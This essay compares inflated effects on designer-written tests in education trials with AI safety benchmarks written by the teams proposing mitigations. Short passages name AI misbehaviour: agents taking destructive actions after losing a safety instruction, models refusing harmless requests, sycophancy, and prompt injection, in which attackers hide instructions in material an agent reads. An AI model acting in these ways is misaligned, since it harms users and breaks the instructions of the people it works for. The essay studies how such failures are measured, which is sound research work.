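# Do safety interventions look better on benchmarks written by their own designers?

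## What a designer's own measure is, in classrooms and in AI safety

In education research, a teaching programme tends to show a larger effect on a test written by its own designers or evaluators than on a test written by somebody else. Reviews have repeatedly found this gap, but researchers still dispute what it means. The designers' or evaluators' test may overstate the programme's effect, or the outside test may miss what the programme teaches. In AI safety research, a team often proposes a mitigation (a change intended to make an AI model behave more safely) and tests it on a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers) that the same team wrote. Are those results inflated in the same way?

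A vocabulary programme in England shows what a designer's own measure looks like in the classroom. In *Oral language intervention in the late primary school years is effective*, Esposito, Lervag and Hulme (2024) studied 296 eight- and nine-year-olds with weak language skills and assigned half of them at random to a 20-week programme. In each session a teaching assistant read a short passage aloud and taught the meaning of chosen words. Afterwards the researchers asked every child to define twelve of those words. Both groups had started at about two out of 12. Children in the programme now averaged 7.0, and the others 4.7. The programme also raised scores on published language tests written by other people, but by much less.

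In the AI case, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, in October 2025 to respond better to users in mental distress. With advice from clinicians, the company had written detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it calls taxonomies, and it used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of responses that complied with the taxonomies rose from 27% before the update to 92% after it. Clinicians who rated responses themselves found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model, so their figure measures a different change.

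### How each field states an effect

An effect size is the difference an intervention makes, in a unit that can be compared across tests. Suppose pupils in a programme average 54 points, pupils outside it average 50, and scores have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 20. The effect size is (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the programme scores higher than about 58% of those outside it.

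On this scale, the vocabulary programme had an effect of 1.09 on the twelve taught words and about 0.40 on the published tests. Esposito and colleagues divided by the spread of scores before the programme, when most children knew few of the words and their scores lay close together. Dividing by the spread afterwards would reduce the 1.09 to about 0.89.

Papers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, mostly report percentages. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail. A typical result is that unsafe answers fell from 30% to 12%, which is a drop of 18 percentage points, or 60% of the baseline failures.

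Reporting gains in percentage points or as a share of baseline failures removed can change how far apart two measures seem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on several sets of prompts before and after the same update. On the new mental-health set, failures fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a drop of 65 points, or 90% of baseline failures. On an older set about users who intend self-harm, they fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a drop of 6 points, or 47%. The gain on the new set is eleven times as large in points but only about twice as large as a share of failures removed. OpenAI wrote both sets, so this difference is not evidence about authorship. Part of it comes from the new set's higher baseline failure rate, because OpenAI built that set around conversations its existing models handled badly.

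Some results don't include enough information for either calculation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but doesn't give the starting rate. The improvement could be from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

Percentages from mitigation papers can't be converted into SDs that are comparable with the education figures. The 20 in the example above is a measure of how much pupils differ from one another. A mitigation paper usually compares one model with and without the mitigation, or a handful of such pairs, and a single model has no spread between test takers. Its results vary from prompt to prompt, and from one attempt to the next on the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's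 scores into these two parts. With pass-or-fail scoring, the failure rate alone determines the total variance. At a failure rate of p the variance is p(1 − p), so the SD is 0.46 when p is 30% and 0.32 when p is 12%. Dividing the 18-point difference by 0.46 gives 0.39, which looks like an education effect size, but a team could change that denominator by using easier or harder prompts, without changing the model.

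Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, put the education gap at 0.14 SD in their sample of trials, but that figure can't be converted into percentage points on a safety benchmark. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models psychological tests made for people, offers a more basic reason for caution. Such tests are calibrated for a defined human population, and their scores need fresh validation outside it. The direction of the gap and the explanations for it may both carry over from classrooms to AI safety, but only evidence from AI studies can establish either.

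### Pupils and models side by side

The parts of a classroom trial nonetheless have recognisable counterparts in a test of a mitigation.

| Classroom and AI counterpart | Vocabulary trial | ChatGPT update |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil / model | 296 children | Two versions of GPT-5 |
| Test question / prompt | A word to define | A difficult conversation |
| Lesson / training data | Passages and word meanings | Training towards the behaviour in the taxonomies |
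| Examiner / judge model (a language model that grades answers) | The research team | OpenAI's grading models |
| Control group / untreated model | 148 children with ordinary teaching | The August version of GPT-5 |

AI researchers can set up a better control group than education researchers can. A school trial has to compare different children, because a child cannot forget a question and take it afresh. A lab can repeatedly give the same model the same prompts with and without the mitigation. Wang calculates the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% and only their overall scores are compared, the difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging over repeated attempts, lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. But this precision applies to problems of the same kind,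 and repetition cannot show how the models would do on problems that another team would have written.

Educational tests and AI benchmarks are less alike in how they are made. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), makers of psychological tests start from a trait, try their questions on many people and gather evidence that the scores reflect the trait, whereas benchmark makers mostly want to rank models on tasks, and validity is not their main concern. An outside test in education therefore often comes with a record of validation, while an outside AI benchmark may not. The only sure advantage of an unvalidated outside benchmark is that its makers had no stake in the mitigation.

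Companies may make little use of outside benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those who worked in industry described relying on internal evaluations, with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), user logs and user feedback, rather than on published benchmarks. Five people are a very small sample, but OpenAI's mental-health figures fit their account.

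### Authorship, overlap and use in development

People who worry about a designer's own measure may be concerned about authorship, overlap or use in development. Authorship is who wrote the measure, including the questions or prompts, the grader and the scoring rule. Overlap is how closely the measure resembles the content of the intervention. Education researchers call this "alignment", which can be confused with AI alignment. Use in development is whether, and how often, the designers looked at scores on the measure while they were still deciding what the intervention would be.

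The three tend to occur together. OpenAI wrote its own mental-health test set and used the same taxonomies to guide both training and grading. It also describes a cycle of measuring, mitigating and measuring again, but does not state how often scores on this set guided a choice. Academic papers can have the same structure. *Beacon* (2025) introduces a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, and sorts sycophantic behaviour into categories. It then builds a mitigation for those categories using steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that shift its behaviour without retraining.

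Yet each property can occur without the others. The nearest real case of authorship alone is a second word list in the vocabulary trial. Esposito and colleagues also asked the children to define six words that the programme did not directly teach. The researchers chose these words too, but the scores arrived after the programme ended, too late to shape it. The effect was 0.35, about a third of the effect on the taught words and close to the 0.40 on other people's tests. Less overlap went with a much smaller effect, even though the researchers, the children and the type of question were the same. Six words in one trial are weak evidence, and some overlap remained because the words occurred in the passages and children could ask what they meant. A purer case would be a list that the designers drew at random from a dictionary and kept sealed until the end.

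A test can overlap with an intervention even when the intervention's designers did not write it. Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, imagine a programme that teaches algebra to sixth-graders a year or more before other pupils meet it. A standardised algebra test would heavily favour the programme's pupils. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) contains a partial AI counterpart. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions to which they had added a line where the user favours a wrong answer. They then tested for sycophancy on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions by other researchers, again inserting an answer that the user suggests. The models had already been trained on this kind of suggestion, though not on the exam questions themselves.

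Designers can use a benchmark in development even if they didn't write it and it doesn't resemble their training data. For example, a team might train twenty versions of a model, score each on a public benchmark of this kind, and release the version with the best score. On 500 prompts with a true failure rate of 12%, chance alone moves a score by about 1.5 points, so even if all twenty versions were equally safe, the best score would probably be a couple of points too good. This need not be misconduct. The developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed named "hill-climbing", repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score, among the intended uses of a safety benchmark.

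A test can be older than a study and still come from people with a stake in the result, so it isn't always clear whether to count it as a designer's own measure. Gilbert and Soland count a test as independent if nobody developed it specifically for the study. By that rule, STAR, a computerised reading test, would count as independent in most studies of Accelerated Reader, a reading programme. But Slavin and Madden note that the programme uses STAR to check progress, and they list it among tests made by researchers or publishers.

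### Treatment-inherent measures

Slavin and Madden call a measure treatment-inherent when it tests content that the treated group learned and the control group was never taught. For example, pupils who study Latin will do far better on a Latin test than pupils who do not, but that result is not evidence that Latin is worth teaching. If the effect were 2.0 on the Latin test and zero on a test of English vocabulary, a review of vocabulary programmes should not average the two. Rogde, Hagen and colleagues (2021) found something like this pattern when they pooled studies of language programmes. The programmes had large effects on the words they taught and limited effects on standardised vocabulary tests, with no clear relation between the two.

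The same test can be treatment-inherent in one comparison and not in another. Slavin and Madden illustrate this with a study of Daisy Quest, software that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. Daisy Quest had an effect of +0.85 compared with unrelated maths and drawing software, but −0.46 on the same measures compared with teachers who taught the same content without computers. The children learned from the software, but less than they would have from a teacher, and only the second comparison could show that.

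Who wrote a measure is secondary in Slavin and Madden's rules for classifying it. They call a test treatment-inherent if only one group studied its content, whoever wrote it, and independent if both groups studied the same content, even if the experimenters wrote it. Long practice with an unusual response format also makes a measure treatment-inherent. By extension, a sycophancy test that repeats the format of the training prompts might raise the same concern.

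The August version of GPT-5 was in roughly the position of the untaught children, since OpenAI graded it on taxonomies that the company used to train its successor. But unlike a child who was never taught phonics, a chatbot that affirms a user's delusion has done something wrong even if no one trained it on the relevant guide, so improvement on such a test set is worth having. It is unclear how much of that improvement carries over to other conversations. OpenAI estimates that the update cut non-compliant mental-health responses by 65% in real traffic, compared with about 90% on the test set. Both figures depend on OpenAI's own taxonomies, and the company warns that these conversations are so rare that they are hard to detect and measure.

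Education researchers draw different conclusions from this. Slavin and Madden want reviews to leave out treatment-inherent results, or at least report them separately. Francis and colleagues, as summarised by Gilbert and Soland, warn that an outside test may overlap too little with a programme to detect effects that matter, which is a reason to keep the designers' measures. Halpin and Gilbert propose splitting the effect into a part that should appear on any good measure of the same trait and a part specific to particular questions.

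## The case for discounting measures written by the designers

Robert Slavin and Nancy Madden, of Johns Hopkins University, explain their objection with an imagined trial of biology lessons. A researcher believes that children should repeat classic experiments, such as the one Pasteur used to refute the idea that life arises spontaneously from lifeless matter. Some classes do this while others do ordinary laboratory work. If she sets a test on the historical experiments, her classes will do better because nobody taught the other children about them. If she sets a general science test, it may miss what her pupils learned. Slavin and Madden accept that she could reasonably report both results. As with the Latin and English tests, they object only when a reviewer averages the two.

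Their reason is that a trial estimates what a programme adds by comparing its pupils with similar pupils who did something else, and the comparison is fair only if both groups had a chance to learn what the test covers. The control classes also learned something in their laboratory hours, but a test on Pasteur doesn't measure it. A test on that laboratory work would presumably favour the control classes for the same reason.

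Slavin and Madden therefore separate reforms of what schools teach from reforms of how they teach it. People who want to teach new content have to argue for it on other grounds, such as developments in the science or what other countries expect pupils to learn. People testing a new teaching method, such as having pupils learn in cooperative groups, can hold the content constant, so any sound achievement test should, within reason, show the improvement. The timing of the test also matters, because kindergartners who are taught early to hear the sounds in words will beat an untaught control group at the end of the year. By the end of first grade, all the children have been learning to read, so a reading test is then fair to both groups.

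Researchers often defend their own tests as reliable and valid. Slavin replied in a HuffPost column that a test could be both and still be useless for comparing children who studied its content with children who did not. A reliable test gives the same answer each time, and validity, as test manuals report it, usually means that scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing. Slavin allows that a researcher's own test may be ideal for checking whether pupils are making progress within the programme.

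### How large the gap is

Slavin and Madden examined how much the choice of measure matters, using the February 2008 versions of three reviews by the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of studies of teaching programmes. The Clearinghouse had a rule against measures that were "overaligned" with a programme, but they found that it averaged treatment-inherent results in with the rest. They picked out every study that used at least one treatment-inherent measure, seven in mathematics and ten in reading. The average effect in mathematics was +0.45 on these measures and −0.03 on the others, and in reading it was +0.51 and +0.06. In three of the five mathematics studies that used both kinds of measure, the programme seemed to help on one kind and harm on the other.

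Some of the Clearinghouse's ratings depended on these results. One randomised study of Saxon Math, a mathematics curriculum, found an effect of +0.65 on an end-of-course test aligned with the programme. Another randomised study and several non-randomised ones had found almost no effect on conventional tests, yet Saxon Math became one of two middle-school mathematics programmes with the top rating. Everyday Mathematics earned the best rating in elementary mathematics from a single experiment, which tested only a kind of geometry that the control classes did not teach. Slavin and Madden feared that if such ratings came to matter commercially, developers would commission studies that used mainly treatment-inherent measures, knowing that these were likely to produce large effects.

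Seventeen studies is a small sample, and Slavin and Madden classified the measures themselves. Several tests that they counted as treatment-inherent measured how fluently a child reads aloud, a skill that schools value whether or not a programme includes practice in it. The Clearinghouse's leaders had defended their policy by arguing that overlap is a matter of degree and nobody can reliably draw a line, but Slavin and Madden thought their own rules made most cases easy to classify. In the reading comparison, the average for independent measures also includes the −0.46 from the study that compared Daisy Quest with a teacher, so it reflects a tougher control group as well as a fairer test. Without that result, the average would be about +0.17 and the gap would shrink from 0.45 to 0.34.

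Larger samples show the same pattern. Alan Cheung and Slavin (2016) analysed 645 studies from 12 reviews of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes. Their abstract appears in *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), on Johns Hopkins's Best Evidence Encyclopedia website. Effects were roughly twice as large on measures made by the experimenters as on independent ones. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. Each difference persisted when Cheung and Slavin controlled for the others.

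Marta Pellegrini, of the University of Florence, analysed every reading and mathematics study that the Clearinghouse had accepted. According to Slavin's column, the average effect was 0.52 on tests written by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 would put the average pupil in a programme ahead of about 70% of pupils outside it, and an effect of 0.19 ahead of about 58%. A school could easily choose the weaker of two programmes if that programme had been evaluated on a test written by researchers or developers and the other on an independent test.

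The same column also lists gaps of 0.48 in reading and 0.45 in mathematics from comparisons within the same studies. These look like Slavin and Madden's results with the subjects swapped, since the averages in Slavin and Madden differ by 0.48 in mathematics and 0.45 in reading. The column's figures should probably not count as additional evidence.

### Comparing measures within the same study

Comparing averages across different studies can mislead. Suppose researchers who evaluate one-to-one tutoring write their own tests, while those who evaluate a whole-school curriculum use state tests. If tutoring has an effect of 0.40 on any test and the curriculum has an effect of 0.10 on any test, the average effect will be 0.30 higher on the researchers' tests, even though the choice of test made no difference. Small trials tend to report larger effects anyway, so they could create a similar gap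 if their researchers write their own tests more often.

A reviewer can adjust statistically for such differences only if somebody recorded them. Comparing two measures within one study also controls for unrecorded differences, because both scores come from the same children, teachers and months of lessons. Any difference between the two effects must therefore have something to do with the measures or with how the researchers used and reported them.

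Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) made both sorts of comparison with the Clearinghouse's data. The education website EdCentral gives the size of their sample as 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes, covering reading, behaviour, and science and mathematics. They sorted the measures into four classes:

- **Independent, broad:** a test of achievement in a whole subject, by people with no part in the study or the programme.
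- **Independent, narrow:** a test of one element of a subject, also by outsiders.
- **Non-independent, developer:** a test by the people who created the programme.
- **Non-independent, researcher:** a test by the authors of the study.

Across studies, the non-independent measures showed larger effects even after Wolf and Harbatkin controlled for study quality and intervention characteristics. They also fitted models with study fixed effects, which give each study its own baseline so that only differences between measures in the same study count. The gap within studies was between 0.24 and 0.32 SD.

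These results rule out several innocent explanations for the gap. Following a programme more faithfully would affect scores on both tests, so it can't explain the gap even if designers who write their own tests also train teachers better. The same is true of a badly matched control group. Wolf and Harbatkin conclude that the gap is not due to differences in how faithfully schools carried out the programmes, in the quality of the studies or in the pupils who took part.

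Wolf and Harbatkin could not, however, separate the effect of who wrote a test from the effect of how closely it matched the programme. Papers often left out the tests that their authors had written, so Wolf and Harbatkin could not classify those tests as broad or narrow. A designer's test probably resembles the programme more closely than a state examination does, and a reviewer who can't see the questions can't tell how much of the gap comes from that resemblance. The comparison within studies also depends on only 67 of the 373 studies, because the rest did not use both independent and non-independent measures. The Clearinghouse chooses studies to review for various purposes, so its collection may not represent education research as a whole.

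Wolf and Harbatkin also examined how closely results on the two kinds of measure correlate in the 50 studies that had both in the same area, such as literacy. They concluded that the two represent "partially but minimally overlapping" traits. If so, a programme's large effect on its designer's test is a poor guide to whether it will raise scores on an independent one, and subtracting 0.3 from the effect would not fix this.

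Unreliable tests could make the two kinds of measure look less related than they are, so Wolf and Harbatkin corrected for this. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

They used the average reliability in the Clearinghouse's data, 0.845, for both kinds, which raises any correlation by about 18%. This corrects only for noise in pupils' scores. Each study's effect size also contains chance error because the number of pupils is limited. That error weakens the correlation too, so the true overlap may be larger than it appears.

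Whatever the exact figure, Wolf and Harbatkin conclude that school officials ultimately have to improve results on independent measures. Even if a designer's test measures something real, it may not measure what those officials are accountable for.

### Mathematics and science

Much of the evidence so far comes from one group. Slavin directed the Johns Hopkins centre that runs the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, and Wolf and Harbatkin say their article builds on his work. Other teams have found similar gaps, which helps because the dispute is partly about whether people with a stake in a result can measure it fairly.

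Williams, Citkowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Mathematics Intervention Effects*, drew 1,109 effect sizes from 191 randomised trials of mathematics programmes in American schools, covering more than a quarter of a million pupils. Effects were 0.30 SD larger on tests created by researchers than on standardised tests. That gap is about as large as the average effect of all the programmes, which was 0.31 SD.

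Every trial in that sample assigned pupils, classes or schools at random, so badly matched control groups cannot explain the gap. Williams and colleagues also analysed the data with both a conventional regression and machine learning, in case the result depended on the model. In both analyses, the type of measure predicted effect size. So did whether technology or a person delivered the lessons, but that is a feature of the programme, not of the research.

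Lynch and colleagues (2019) reviewed programmes in science and mathematics and found a gap of 0.27 SD. In both reviews, who wrote the test predicted the size of the reported effect better than any other methodological factor. In the review by Lynch and colleagues, which included studies without random assignment, it predicted effect size better than randomisation did. Random assignment is still needed to be sure that a programme caused a difference.

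The gaps in these later reviews, at around 0.3, are smaller than the 0.45 and 0.48 that Slavin and Madden found, possibly because the reviewers sorted measures differently. Slavin and Madden asked whether the control group had studied the content, while the later reviewers mainly asked who had written the test. If a test's overlap with the taught content matters more than who wrote it, sorting by overlap would produce the larger gap. The vocabulary trial in England is consistent with this, since its researchers wrote both word lists and found a much smaller effect on the words they had not taught. But the reviews cover different programmes and years, so this comparison is only suggestive.

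### Who runs or pays for the study

A developer can also influence a trial without writing the test. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, by Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, summarises their 2020 paper comparing evaluations that developers conducted or funded with evaluations by independent parties. Within the same programme, the developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average, after controls for other features of the studies and programmes.

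This concerns who runs or funds a study, not who wrote the measure. A company may hire an outside evaluator who uses a state test, and a university researcher with no connection to a product may write a new test to evaluate it. In practice, though, the two overlap. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covered an earlier draft of the paper, lists developers' habit of writing their own tests among the possible reasons for the larger effects. The 1.7 therefore can't be added to the gap between measures as if it were an unrelated bias.

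The draft covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Eighteen of the programmes had studies of both kinds, and for those, effects were about 80% larger in the developers' studies. Better products would not explain this difference, because the programmes were the same. According to the published abstract, the programmes evaluated by developers "were not simply more effective".

Wolf and colleagues are less sure why the difference exists. They found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results. A government agency or foundation that pays for a trial usually expects a report whatever the outcome, whereas a developer can choose not to release one or can leave out the outcomes that went badly. Wolf speculated to The Hechinger Report that a company might call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

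Selective publication alone could produce a ratio of this size. Suppose a programme has a true effect of 0.10, and trial estimates vary around it by chance with an SD of 0.15. About a quarter of the trials will then find no benefit or a negative effect. If the developer releases only the rest, their average effect will be about 0.16, or 1.6 times the true effect, even if every trial used an independent test and an honest analysis.

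Researchers can also leave out pupils. Wolf found one developer study that removed some pupils from the treatment group after random assignment. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled another study in which struggling readers who did not finish the programme were left out of the treatment group's results, while similar readers were kept in the control group's. This would raise the apparent effect on every measure, whoever wrote the measure.

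Comparing measures within a study protects against some of these problems but not all. An unpublished trial is missing from both sides of the comparison, and dropping weak pupils makes the programme look better on both tests. But if a team writes its own test, finds no effect and reports only the standardised result, a low result is missing from the designer-written side alone. If teams drop disappointing results on their own tests more often than on well-known ones, part of the gap within studies will come from selective reporting.

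### What the review bodies exclude

Reviewers have to turn this evidence into rules. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia focuses on studies whose measures cover content that both the control pupils and the programme's pupils studied. This rule about overlap follows directly from the argument about the control group.

Evidence for ESSA, a website from the same Johns Hopkins centre, long had a stricter rule. It rates programmes under the Every Student Succeeds Act, the 2015 US law that requires some low-achieving schools seeking federal improvement funds to choose programmes backed by evidence. Its *Standards and Procedures* (2024), in the version then in force, excluded any test made by a study's researchers or a programme's developers, regardless of content. A separate clause excluded tests of content taught only to the treatment group, even if outsiders wrote them. In HuffPost's *Reviewing Social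 and Emotional Learning for ESSA*, Slavin called this "a hard line on objectivity" and justified it by citing the inflated effects on such measures.

Excluding every test written by an intervention's designers is easier than judging how much each test overlaps with what was taught. A reviewer can usually find out who wrote a test, even when the paper doesn't print the questions. Judging overlap requires the questions, the lesson materials and some knowledge of what the control classes were doing. But a rule based on authorship also excludes carefully made tests that favour neither group.

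Evidence for ESSA has since relaxed the ban. The version of its *Standards and Procedures* (2026) that took effect in June lets a study use a measure created by its researchers or the developer under three conditions. The study must give evidence that the measure is reliable and valid, show that the measure's design, selection and scoring are unlikely to favour the treatment group, and explain why independent measures were unavailable or unsuitable. The second condition addresses Slavin's objection most directly, since reliability and validity alone do not make a comparison fair. The standards still exclude tests that mainly cover material unique to the programme and tests that a pupil's own teacher or tutor gives individually just for the study.

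Authorship has thus become a reason to examine a measure more closely, while heavy overlap still disqualifies it. Whether a measure is accepted matters because a significant benefit on just one acceptable measure can earn a programme the highest rating, if the study meets the other requirements and no significant harm outweighs the benefit.

Whether the old ban was too strict depends on what causes the gap. Reviewers have found larger effects on designers' measures in several subjects, in randomised trials and within individual studies, so the association is well established. But the studies in these reviews didn't randomly assign who wrote the test. Designers' tests may give treated pupils an unfair advantage, or independent tests may miss real learning, as defenders of designers' tests argue. Either would produce a gap, and the average effects in these reviews aren't enough to distinguish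 the two explanations.

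## The case for keeping measures written by the designers

Defenders of designers' measures argue that the smaller effect found on the independent test may understate what a programme achieved. A state mathematics test samples a whole year of teaching, so a programme that greatly improves one part of the subject may barely raise the total score.

Suppose a programme teaches only fractions and raises pupils' chance of answering a fraction question correctly from 50% to 70%. A state test has 40 questions, four of them on fractions, so the average pupil gains 0.8 points. If total scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the effect size is 0.10. On a test of 20 fraction questions, the average pupil gains 4 points, and with a standard deviation of 5 points the effect size is 0.80. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a trial would need about 25 pupils in each group with the fractions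 test and about 1,570 with the state test. With 150 in each group, a trial using the state test would detect the benefit only about one time in seven.

### How an outside test can miss real learning

Gilbert and Soland call a test like this under-aligned. They cite Francis, Kulesz and colleagues (2022), whose evidence points to a slightly different problem. Francis and colleagues compared a reading test that researchers wrote for eighth-graders with a widely used standardised one, and found the two "quite comparable". They then simulated programmes with effects of various sizes and found that the standardised test might not reliably detect small and moderate effects, depending on the pupils' range of ability.

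The difficulty of the questions could explain this. In the models test makers commonly use, an improvement that raises a pupil's chance of success from 50% to 57% on a question at the right level raises it only from 5% to 7% on one that is far too hard. A struggling reader can therefore improve without scoring many more points, even on a test whose content suits the programme. This is a good reason to check an outside test's difficulty before concluding that a programme did nothing, but it is weak evidence about the average gap in education, because Francis and colleagues studied one pair of tests in one school grade.

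Researchers can combine narrow and broad tests by writing questions at several distances from the lessons, which shows how far the learning extends. *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model*, a brief from CEPR, an education research centre at Harvard, describes such a trial. The researchers gave 7,797 third-graders a reading test with passages near to, moderately far from and far from what a reading programme had taught. The average effect was small and not statistically significant. But the total score hid positive effects that CEPR reports on particular questions, especially those about the moderately distant passages, which related to the programme's social studies lessons.

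This partly supports the defenders. Gilbert and Soland classify the test as researcher-developed, so a designer's own measure can also miss an effect when researchers reduce it to one score. Anyone who searches thirty questions after finding no overall effect will probably find a few that look promising by chance. Simulations in the same study showed that researchers understate their uncertainty if they ignore differences between questions and generalise beyond the particular test they used.

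Matthew Kraft, who proposed benchmarks for judging effect sizes in education, takes a middle position. According to Gilbert and Soland's summary of his 2020 paper, he accepts that a researcher's own test can match a programme more closely, but warns that a large effect on it can mislead if it reflects narrow knowledge that doesn't generalise easily. Fractions, for example, are a small part of mathematics, but pupils need them for algebra and much else. Learning the twelve words in the English vocabulary trial mainly helps children with those words, unless it also helps them to learn or understand others.

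### The What Works Clearinghouse's compromise

The What Works Clearinghouse has changed the practice that Slavin and Madden criticised, at least for most reading and mathematics outcomes. It now has one rule about overlap and another about authorship.

The rule about overlap applies to every measure. Version 5.0 of the What Works Clearinghouse handbook rejects any measure that is "overaligned" with the programme, which it defines as giving "an unfair advantage to one group or condition over another". A measure is overaligned if content or materials that only one group received might affect scores other than through learning educationally relevant material. This can happen when the measure is tailored to that group or when the group has practised the format. A test that uses reading passages or vocabulary from the programme's lessons would probably be rejected.

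The handbook makes an exception for material that has to be taught. No child can recite the alphabet without having learned it, so an alphabet test is acceptable even if only one group had lessons on it. Reading comprehension is different because a child can improve at it without studying any particular passage. The leaders of each review team decide which measures are overaligned, and they can ask subject experts whether the content is broadly relevant to education. The leaders can therefore use their judgement in the cases that Slavin and Madden wanted to settle with fixed rules.

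The rule about authorship determines how much a measure counts. A measure is "nonindependent" in either of two cases:

- The programme's developers wrote it.
- The study's authors wrote it, and there is no documented use of it by separate research teams, apart from the programme.

To establish wider use, the Clearinghouse looks for at least two studies by research teams that don't overlap and don't include a programme's developer. A developer's test counts as independent when somebody uses it to evaluate another developer's programme. So STAR, the reading test that Accelerated Reader uses to check progress, would presumably count as independent in a study of an unrelated programme but not in a study of Accelerated Reader.

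The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) limits main findings to those from independent measures in most areas of literacy, in mathematics and in broad academic achievement. Readers can still see findings from nonindependent measures, but these are supplemental and don't affect a programme's effectiveness rating. The restriction doesn't apply to science, social science, behaviour or mental health.

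In the vocabulary trial, the twelve taught words would probably count as overaligned. The six words that the programme did not directly teach might pass that rule, but the researchers wrote that list too, so it could supply only a supplemental finding. The Clearinghouse might reject the list altogether, because it generally rejects very narrow measures. In Slavin and Madden's imagined biology trial, the test on Pasteur would face no penalty for its authorship, because biology is a science. Whether the reviewers accepted it would depend on whether they thought the control classes had been at an unfair disadvantage.

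### The argument from new failures

AI safety researchers have a further reason to write their own measures, which is that many of the failures they study are new. The argument has three premises:

1. When researchers discover a new kind of failure, no benchmark for it exists.
2. The people who discovered it therefore have to write one.
3. Their benchmark may be the only measure that can detect whether a mitigation works.

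If all three are true, a strict rule against designers' measures would leave AI developers with no evidence about the newest failures.

Some failures lack a benchmark. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task its software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary, which may omit a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". Agents have taken destructive actions in real incidents after losing instructions this way. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure, so a team with a mitigation would have had to write its own test.

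But new benchmarks are quickly filling the gaps. Li, Fung and colleagues count two agent-safety benchmarks in 2023 and 40 by early 2026, nine of them mainly about the risks of several agents working together. Seven benchmarks deal mainly with an agent's memory, but they concentrate on attacks, such as planting malicious content for the agent to retrieve later, rather than on cases where the agent simply loses its instructions. A team that claims to have found a new failure should therefore check whether an existing benchmark tests that particular failure, not just the same broad category.

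The premise that the discoverers must write the benchmark is weaker. Somebody has to turn the failure into prompts and a scoring rule, but a different team can propose the mitigation, which makes the benchmark independent of it from the start. Where one team does both, the Clearinghouse's approach suggests treating the lack of independence as temporary, since a study author's measure can become independent once enough other teams have used it. Waiting for that is risky if people are already using the faulty model. It would therefore be reasonable for the first paper on a new failure to rely on its authors' benchmark, but much less reasonable for the fifth paper to do so.

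Over-refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmless requests, is good evidence that only a new benchmark can detect some fixes. Ordinary refusal benchmarks measure how often models decline harmful requests, so a model that declined everything would score very well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal. A team that fixed over-refusal but tested only on refusal benchmarks might have seen no benefit, or even an apparent loss of safety.

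The new benchmarks were useful because of their content, though, and people with no stake in a mitigation could have written the same content. Researchers can now check over-refusal benchmarks against each other, since more than one exists. Desai and colleagues did this by predicting whether each model would pass each prompt. For a pair of over-refusal benchmarks, predictions that assumed one underlying trait worked nearly as well as predictions that assumed a separate trait for each benchmark. When they paired an over-refusal benchmark with a refusal benchmark, assuming separate traits worked much better. Evidence like this could show that a designer's new benchmark measures something real and distinct.

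An existing benchmark may also be too easy, a problem similar to the one Francis and colleagues found with reading tests. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Even in the harder of the benchmark's two settings, the attacks never succeeded against ten of the models, so no mitigation could have improved those models' scores. But on AgentDojo, another prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded against the same ten models between 50% and 100% of the time. A team working on prompt injection could therefore have switched to AgentDojo instead of writing its own benchmark.

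### Independent benchmarks can be invalid too

Defenders of designers' benchmarks can also question the alternative, since an outsider's benchmark may not measure what its name suggests.

Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether four benchmarks rank agents similarly on safety. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover prompt injection, AgentHarm covers harmful tasks that a user requests, and ODCV-Bench covers agents that break rules under pressure to meet a target. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement, and got 0.10. Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks' rankings agreed no better than chance.

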